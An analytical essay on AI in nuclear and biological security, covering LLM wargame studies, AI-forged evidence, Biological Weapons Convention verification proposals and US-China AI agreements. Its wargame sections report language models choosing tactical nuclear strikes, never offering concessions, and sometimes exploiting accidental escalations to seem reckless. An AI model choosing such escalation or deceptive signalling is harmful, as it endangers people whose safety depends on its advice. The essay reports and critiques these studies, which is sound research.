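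In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five AI models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, repeating each scenario ten times. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

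In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
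|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% |

These percentages come from only 14 appearances per model, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents Payne had built into the game.

The accidents were the part of the games closest to a false alarm. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was unintended. The other player saw an escalation and could not tell whether it was deliberate. About 86% of the games had at least one accident. Some players then tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the rival would now think them reckless.

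After a rival's nuclear threat or attack, the models reduced the violence only 25% of the time, and none ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger but simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, for 380,560 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Most of these recommended threats, since no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of responses.

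The two studies disagree less than it might seem. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision would have a 33% chance of choosing it at least once in 20 decisions, and Payne's longer games lasted about that many turns. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, the models and how each game rewarded winning.

### How much the answer depends on the question

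The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. In the work by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one run out of five, and five staff officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one will get a nuclear recommendation.

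A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy rather than prejudice. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

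Deadlines mattered even more in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed. Still, a developer who tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests prompts in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

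### Why a simulation is not a forecast

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises, so a game in which players use them most of the time is clearly missing something. Real leaders may die in the war they start, and they have allies, generals and voters who can object. They can also telephone the other side or wait a day.

The rules of the games also push players towards some choices. Payne told the models that they led rival superpowers, gave one superpower a risk-tolerant leader, and scored the game by territory until one side won. A model that acts recklessly in that leader's role may just be following instructions. Jensen and colleagues offered only five options in a crisis, and none was to ask for more information. When they added "None of the above" for a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses.

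Jensen and colleagues also did not collect human answers to the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether GLM, with a rate of 23%, is more aggressive than a group of officials would be. The results apply only to the versions they tested, and a military system with its own documents and instructions could behave quite differently.

These studies are more useful as evidence about the advice AI models give. They show that a model can recommend talks one time and a nuclear threat the next, even when the question is the same or only slightly different. A staff officer who reads one fluent answer can't see that variation. Staff could at least reveal it by running the prompt many times and showing the leader all the answers.

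### How to manufacture an accusation

Even without a false alarm, a government that wants to accuse a rival can forge evidence, such as a satellite picture of a laboratory, a leaked memo or hospital figures showing an unusual cluster of illness. AI makes it easier to produce several forgeries that agree with one another and so look like independent confirmation.

*Evidence Poisoning*, an essay by the Dutch open-source investigator Nico Dekens, is about false material that looks like evidence by the time it reaches investigators. Its cases are hypothetical, so they show how the problem could work, but not how common it is. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, republished the essay in 2026 on his site, The Trench. The site's introduction relates it to the history of disputed chemical and biological weapons allegations, in which it says propagandists often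 plant supporting claims years before an incident.

In a typical case, an anonymous account posts a fake screenshot. Other accounts repost it, a low-quality website writes about the posts, and an AI search tool reports that "several online sources" support the claim. An analyst might count four or five sources, but they all come from the same screenshot. Dekens advises investigators to look for the earliest appearance of a claim, work out who copied whom, and treat an AI summary only as a lead.

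Software that detects fakes would catch only some false evidence. A genuine video of sick people in a hospital becomes false evidence if someone changes the date and place in the caption, even though the footage is unaltered. False health data are also hard to detect, because a spreadsheet has none of the visual flaws, such as wrong shadows or blurred edges, that can reveal a faked image. Investigators would need to see the original clinic records, speak to the doctors and test samples from patients, which the accusing or accused government may not allow.

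A forgery can be useful even if few people believe it. Lentzos and Bowsher write that disinformation campaigns about CBRN threats aim to erode trust in institutions and scientific expertise. National Defense University's *Russian Information Manipulation About Chemical Weapons* describes how Russia spreads false claims through bots, state media, embassies and statements at international meetings. If the public comes to think that all evidence of chemical weapons use is propaganda, a government that has used them will find it easier to deny doing so.

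Officials can also do this kind of damage without any foreign forger. While Tulsi Gabbard was US Director of National Intelligence, her office released four slides about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* reports that one slide was an AI-generated map of Ukraine with geographical mistakes. The monitoring project DisinfoWatch found no evidence of biological weapons production in the slides, but says they revived Russia's old accusations. The map's mistakes were probably harmless in themselves, but the slides were useful to Moscow because they came from an official source.

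No government is publicly known to have used force because of AI-made evidence of a chemical or biological attack. The yellow rain case suggests that a sincere mistake can have much the same effect as fabricated evidence, because Haig's officials seem to have believed their accusations.

### Does a faster warning calm leaders or hurry them?

Some people expect faster warning to calm leaders because it gives them longer to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, leaders must decide by minute 25, and ground radar can first detect the missile at minute 15. If AI brings the first satellite report forward from minute 5 to minute 2, leaders have three more minutes to wake advisers, call the other side and look for faults. They still get the radar data ten minutes before they have to decide.

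The pessimists doubt that leaders will keep the original deadline. If commanders now have a report at minute 2 and fear that an attack will destroy their communications, they may plan to decide by minute 12. The radar data would then arrive too late to expose a false alarm. According to Payne's summary of his work, the political scientist James Johnson argued in 2023 that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

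Evidence from conventional war favours the pessimists. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US military used an AI system called Maven in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time, so commanders seem to have used much of the time they saved for more strikes. But they were already at war and wanted to move quickly, whereas a leader who gets a nuclear warning in peacetime has strong reason to hope it is false.

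The aircraft experiment provides weak evidence about how pressure affects people's use of AI advice. In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after the AI's advice, according to Horowitz and Kahn. The researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so haste may not have been the cause. A better test would give officers the same false alarm, vary whether the first report arrived early or late, and let them choose when to act.

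## Verification and agreements that could limit the competition

Much of this competition starts when a government can't check something, such as what a rival's laboratory is for or who caused an outbreak. Treaties give inspectors access that can settle some such doubts about nuclear and chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives nobody a right to inspect. Its members came closest to adding inspections in 2001, when the United States stopped them. The US government now says that AI could help verify compliance with the convention.

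### Why the 2001 talks failed

In the 1990s BWC members began negotiating a legally binding addition to the convention. The draft would have obliged them to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected it, upending seven years of negotiation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*

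US officials doubted that the system would catch cheats, since forbidden and legitimate work look so alike. Suppose inspectors find equipment that 95% of secret weapons laboratories have, but that 80% of vaccine laboratories have too. If they had put the chance that the site was making weapons at 1%, the find would raise it to only about 1.2%. Evidence found at 60% of guilty sites but only 0.1% of innocent ones, as undeclared enriched uranium might be, would raise it to 86%. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that staff can clean a biological laboratory quickly, so the best evidence may be gone before inspectors arrive.

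Companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A drug maker may spend years developing a microbial strain or a manufacturing process, and a visitor could pass it to a competitor by taking photographs or a sample. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem, and their rules let a site cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Covering equipment may not be enough in biology, because the sample itself may be the secret.

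Governments also feared exposing their defence work, because a list of a laboratory's projects shows which organisms a country fears and which it can't yet detect or treat. The United States in particular would have found it awkward to declare its copy of a Soviet bomblet and the other secret work that the New York Times disclosed that September.

These objections are hard to satisfy all at once, because more thorough visits would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible.

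### From New York to Geneva

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead efforts to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the 2001 draft. Jean Pascal Zanders notes in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench) that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan.

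Russia welcomed the idea almost at once. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called it "brilliant in itself" and suggested negotiating it and writing it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft.

A month later the United States (2025) described the plan to the UN First Committee, which deals with disarmament, as a "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation. It had earlier described a single system for verification. It invited other states to join but gave no technical details.

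The fullest public account came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could:

- improve the yearly reports that members send one another, and help them fill in the forms;
- flag research that might be a problem;
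- help governments watch supply chains, detect incidents early and trace their cause;
- screen orders for synthetic DNA.

According to Zanders, DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. The speakers then avoided questions about how to prepare AI for verification and how to show that it works.

Zanders was openly disappointed. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), part of an independent series of reports on BWC meetings, is more neutral but also says that many aspects of the proposal remained unresolved. It adds that DiNanno's presence showed the proposal had high-level attention. Although Russia had praised the American proposal, its procedural objections on the same day cut the convention members' annual meeting from three days to one.

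The public record of 2026 adds very little about the design. When BWC members met in August, the only working paper submitted by the opening day was Iran's, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The US government may also lack the staff to develop the idea. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration and now relies on a handful, including a part-time RAND employee and an Air Force doctor, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which cites the Washington Post.

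### What the system would have to settle

The Georgetown article tries to fill in some of the missing details. The table compares its suggestions with what US officials have said.

| Question | US officials | Georgetown Security Studies Review |
|---|---|---|
| What data would it use? | Yearly reports, research and supply chains are possibilities | Yearly reports, plus public budgets, purchases, papers and patents |
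| Who would supply them? | States that join the effort | Members, on forms that computers can read more easily |
| Who would run the model? | The United States would lead, perhaps with a UN role | Unsettled, but many states would resist control by one country or company |
| What would count as a finding? | Not stated | A lead for a person to check, never a verdict |
| How could a state contest it? | Not stated | It would get the reasons and time for a written reply, followed by formal consultations |

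The yearly reports have large gaps. In 2025, 113 of the 189 members submitted one, and 74 of those restricted access to it. That left 39 public reports, about one for every five members. A model limited to public data would have the most information about the most open states.

A program that flags oddities in the documents states publish could penalise the more open states. Suppose each document has a 1% chance of containing a harmless oddity that the program flags. A state that publishes 300 documents has a 95% chance of at least one flag, while a state that publishes 20 has an 18% chance. Ministers in the open state might reasonably conclude that they should publish less. Developers could adjust for the number of documents, but the program still couldn't assess what a secretive state left out.

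Choosing who runs the model is mainly a political problem. If the United States ran it, China and Russia would be sending data about their laboratories to a rival with very large intelligence agencies, and American officials would object just as strongly to a Chinese operator. The BWC's support unit would be more acceptable, but it could hardly build or audit an advanced model on a budget of about 2 million dollars a year. Several states could instead run their own models on the same data and compare the results. Matching results would be useful evidence if the models tended to make different mistakes.

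The BWC bans anything relevant to biological weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the "general purpose criterion". The criterion extends the convention to organisms nobody has discovered yet, but it also makes purpose the main thing to establish. An AI program might detect that a laboratory has abruptly stopped publishing, but it couldn't determine whether the work had become secret or the director had retired. At most, it could identify something worth investigating.

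Answering a specific question may require a state to reveal commercial or defence secrets, and concern about revealing such secrets helped defeat the 2001 draft. If the state refuses to answer, the others learn little, since a state that is complying might refuse too. They can take the matter to the Security Council, but a veto can block it there.

The Georgetown article proposes a voluntary one-year trial that would use only members' reports and public information. Its organisers would judge success by whether the reports became more complete, how many questions states settled, how many members took part, and whether they found the process fair. These measures would show whether the system is useful, but not how many weapons programmes it would miss. To measure that, the organisers would need cases with known answers. They could mix real files with invented ones, some of which describe a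 hidden programme. The result would depend on how realistic the invented programmes were.

### The case for trying, and the case against

Fluegel accepts that AI will not solve the verification problem, but he supports engaging with the proposal for political reasons, since the United States has long resisted high-profile plans to strengthen the BWC and its president has now asked for one. He suggests that other members appeal to the administration's wish to export American AI, for example by asking for tools that help poorer countries with biomedical research and yearly reports. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity would be lost without quick action, and little seems to have happened since.

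In a two-part analysis for INSS, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano say they think AI could look for signs of engineering in genetic data, spot suspicious patterns in purchases and research partnerships, and combine medical and environmental data to give earlier warning of outbreaks. These uses could deter violations by making them more likely to be detected.

They are too confident that deep-learning models can distinguish engineered organisms from natural ones. In the blinded test described earlier, GUARDIAN missed more than a third of samples with inserted genes. Purchases are weak evidence too, because ordinary laboratories buy the same things.

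In the second part of their analysis, they warn that states may reject AI-based checks because they want control over their own data, fear espionage or can't see how the model reached its answer. They also warn that states with better AI could use it to hide forbidden work while appearing to comply, and that somebody could feed the system forged evidence and use its output to accuse a rival. They therefore want common standards for sharing data, auditing systems and validating models. A later article, *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026), concludes that AI can assist analysts but can't replace human judgement about whether a state has broken the treaty.

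*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also covers national controls. It considers how AI and distributed ledgers might help governments oversee laboratories and control exports. Several parties hold copies of a distributed ledger, so nobody can change an entry unnoticed. A ledger would show if a laboratory later altered its inventory, but not whether the original inventory was accurate.

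Zanders complains that there is still no verification concept to assess. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

The modest version of the American proposal still seems worth trying. Software that translates yearly reports, points out gaps and suggests polite questions could clear up some misunderstandings about ordinary laboratories at little cost. It would do almost nothing about a secret programme that left no trace in public data, and would have no effect on the search for nuclear launchers. Calling it a verification system could do harm if governments took "no flags" to mean that a state had complied.

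### A draft that is nine-tenths agreed

BWC members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but later scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026. On 18 August, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, announced that delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

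After the session, the support unit gave a figure of 93.5%, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure because it includes text that delegates had agreed only in informal talks. Such agreement does not always hold. On the first day in August, several delegations declined to confirm in the formal meeting what they had accepted informally, and Meyer asked them why they had bothered to send anyone to the earlier talks.

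All of the agreement is conditional in any case. The group works by consensus, and if members can't agree on the whole report, nobody has to stand by the individual paragraphs. The remaining text also includes some of the oldest disputes:

- Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep those decisions to themselves. CBW Events thinks this is probably the hardest issue.
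- The United States objects to letting bodies that are not members, such as the EU, pay into a fund for cooperation and assistance. Most of the others who spoke wanted more donors.
- Members disagree about how much their annual meeting may decide and where new bodies would need consensus.

Everyone accepts that there should be a new group to discuss verification. In February the United States wanted the group to look only at the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many others wanted a wider scope. In August the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally binding". By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed nearly all the details of what the group might discuss.

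If the report passes, it will lead to more talks about verification but will not provide inspectors or an AI system. The Review Conference in 2027 would have to set up the group, and the next conference is not due until 2032. Meyer has suggested looking for measures that could take effect in 2027.

The Working Group has five working days left, in a final session due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, expects agreement but warned that without it "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That might help investigate alleged attacks, but it would do less about suspicious laboratories because the protocol bans only the use of biological weapons.

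### What the chemical weapons inspectorate is doing

The draft BWC report would also create a body to advise members on science. Speakers at a meeting organised by the UN's disarmament research institute discussed the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as one model (UNIDIR, 2026). Its 25 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Speakers also said that a report that records disagreement can be more useful than one that hides it. If every report on AI tools needed consensus, one expert could block a finding that a tool favoured by a government doesn't work.

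The OPCW has started to study AI for its own work. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, ran a competition for research projects, and set up a temporary working group of experts under its advisory board. The work it has made public is still mostly preparatory, so it provides little evidence of how many violations an AI tool would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

Chemical inspectors are better placed to use AI than a future biological inspectorate would be. OPCW members have to declare relevant plants and stocks, and the organisation has records from nearly three decades of inspections. AI could compare declarations with trade figures, suggest which plants to visit, or help chemists match a sample with a reference library. Inspectors could then check the results on site.

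This would reduce doubts about whether states' declarations are complete, but software can't make states willing to act on what it finds. No OPCW member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another, although many have accused one another of violations. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports that members were to consider the 2027 programme and budget at their conference in late November, under a new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior.

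### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Alvira, 2025, *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*). They also agreed to be careful with military AI in general.

The statement addresses one fear, that a rival might let a machine launch its missiles. A government that believes the promise has one less reason to prepare for a sudden automated attack. But the two leaders did not define human control or arrange a way to verify it, and satellites can't observe the procedures inside a command post.

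Most of the ways AI could mislead a leader would not break the promise of human control. A president who reads a confidently worded but false summary and has six minutes to respond still makes the decision personally. People were also formally in charge of the Patriot batteries in 2003. A more useful agreement might also cover warning systems, for example by requiring officers to confirm an alarm with a second kind of sensor before treating it as real.

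Trump and Xi apparently went further in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations without clear limits on which decisions people must make.

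Alvira doubts that nuclear-armed states will discuss their command systems openly at NPT meetings. She suggests that members begin with less sensitive subjects, such as AI tools for IAEA inspectors. That could build some habits of cooperation, though an agreement on early warning would still be far off.

### A line for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". In a speech that November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state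 news agency. He said they were still establishing the incident channel.

The main use of a direct channel between governments would be to stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. This mistake happened in Payne's simulated crises, where only one player knew that an escalation was unintended. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese network, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that it was deliberate. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. If governments make that call after 90% of accidents but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story, the chance that it was an accident rises to 75%. If they lie after 80% of deliberate attacks, it rises only to 53%. A channel is therefore more useful if both sides have already used it honestly for minor incidents.

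A government can report only the safety incidents and dangerous capabilities it knows about. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about them. The main federal testing centre has a budget of 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI safety among several agencies and has no central body for it.

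The channel's scope may also be narrow. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's own models, according to Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The two countries would presumably have to use other diplomatic or military lines to discuss a suspicious outbreak or a false missile warning, unless an AI model had caused it.

The wider talks might also ease suspicions about biology. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) applies Jervis's work on perception to AI and argues that distrust can spread from one area of rivalry to another. If American leaders describe AI as enormously powerful and try to keep China from getting it, Beijing may also become more suspicious of American work in biology. Discussing how each side prevents misuse of its models could reduce some of that suspicion. None of these measures limits the satellites, sensors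 or missiles that threaten nuclear forces, so a state that fears for its launchers would have about as much reason as before to build more of them.

### Opening defence laboratories to visitors

Visits deal more directly with the fear that a defensive laboratory is hiding weapons work, and they can help even if they are imperfect. In the earlier game, discovering a secret laboratory lowered one state's confidence in its rival's restraint from 80% to 64%, enough to make the first state arm. If the rival now invites inspectors, and 90% of restrained states would satisfy them, the effect depends on how many arming states could fool the inspectors.

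| Arming states that would pass the visit | Confidence after a satisfactory visit |
|---|---|
| 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 64% |

In the first case, the visit restores all the lost confidence, even though it would miss two in five weapons programmes. In the second, confidence only just reaches the two-thirds the state needs to show restraint, and in the last, the visit has no effect.

A visit can wrongly cast doubt on a restrained state. With the numbers in the first row, an unsatisfactory result would reduce confidence to 23%, yet one restrained state in ten would get such a result, perhaps because its staff refused to open a room. Governments would be more willing to take part if they could explain a refusal or offer other evidence before anyone published a conclusion.

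Some countries have already opened laboratories voluntarily. Germany let foreign experts visit a military microbiology institute in 2016. Two years later Georgia invited experts to a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of secret weapons work, but Russia did not take part and went on making accusations. Visits can reassure a government that is unsure about a laboratory, but they are much less useful when a government wants to keep making the accusation.

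Russia has proposed that members report on their military biological laboratories abroad. This would mainly affect the United States, so Russia's motives are easy to question, but the information could still be useful if every state had to report on its laboratories at home in similar detail.

### Sharing disease data

If countries shared samples and genetic sequences quickly, outside scientists could check whether an outbreak looked natural before a government accused anyone. This would reduce the risk that a false accusation leads to escalation. Sharing wouldn't reveal a weapons programme that had not released a pathogen, and officials could still withhold or falsify data.

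Negotiators have struggled to agree even on sharing pathogens for public health. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed its system for sharing pathogens. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced a deal, and the new target is May 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

WHO member states disagree over sharing pathogen data and vaccines, a dispute that has little to do with weapons. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries fear handing over the data without a guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. In January 2025, Trump also ordered the United States to leave the WHO, so a WHO system might lack the country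 with some of the best laboratories.

A security agreement that demanded still more data, and allowed intelligence agencies to use it, would probably make developing countries more reluctant. It may be easier to begin with a narrower arrangement in which a few laboratories in different countries test the same samples from a suspicious outbreak and publish their results together. Such an arrangement would have been useful to the United States before it accused the Soviet Union over yellow rain.

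### Testing the tools together

States could also test their detection software on the same cases without sharing their secret data. An organiser both sides trust would prepare the cases and withhold the answers. Each state would then run its own software and report the results. RADAI already works roughly like this for radiation detectors, and the FELIX programme used hidden samples to test for genetic engineering.

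If an American program classifies a virus as engineered, a Chinese official who has seen the program raise only two false alarms in 1,000 shared test cases has some reason to take the finding seriously. Without any knowledge of its error rate, the official can easily dismiss the finding as propaganda. Test results could also restrain American officials, who would find it harder to claim certainty if everyone knew that the program wrongly flagged one natural sample in five.

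Common testing would make false accusations less likely and true ones more believable, but it wouldn't show what a laboratory is for or whether a leader intends to attack. A detailed list of the cases a program missed could help someone avoid detection, so the organisers could publish the overall error rates and give the details only to the developers. States would probably keep their best military systems out of the tests, so it makes sense to start with radiation detectors and outbreak software, where they have less to hide.
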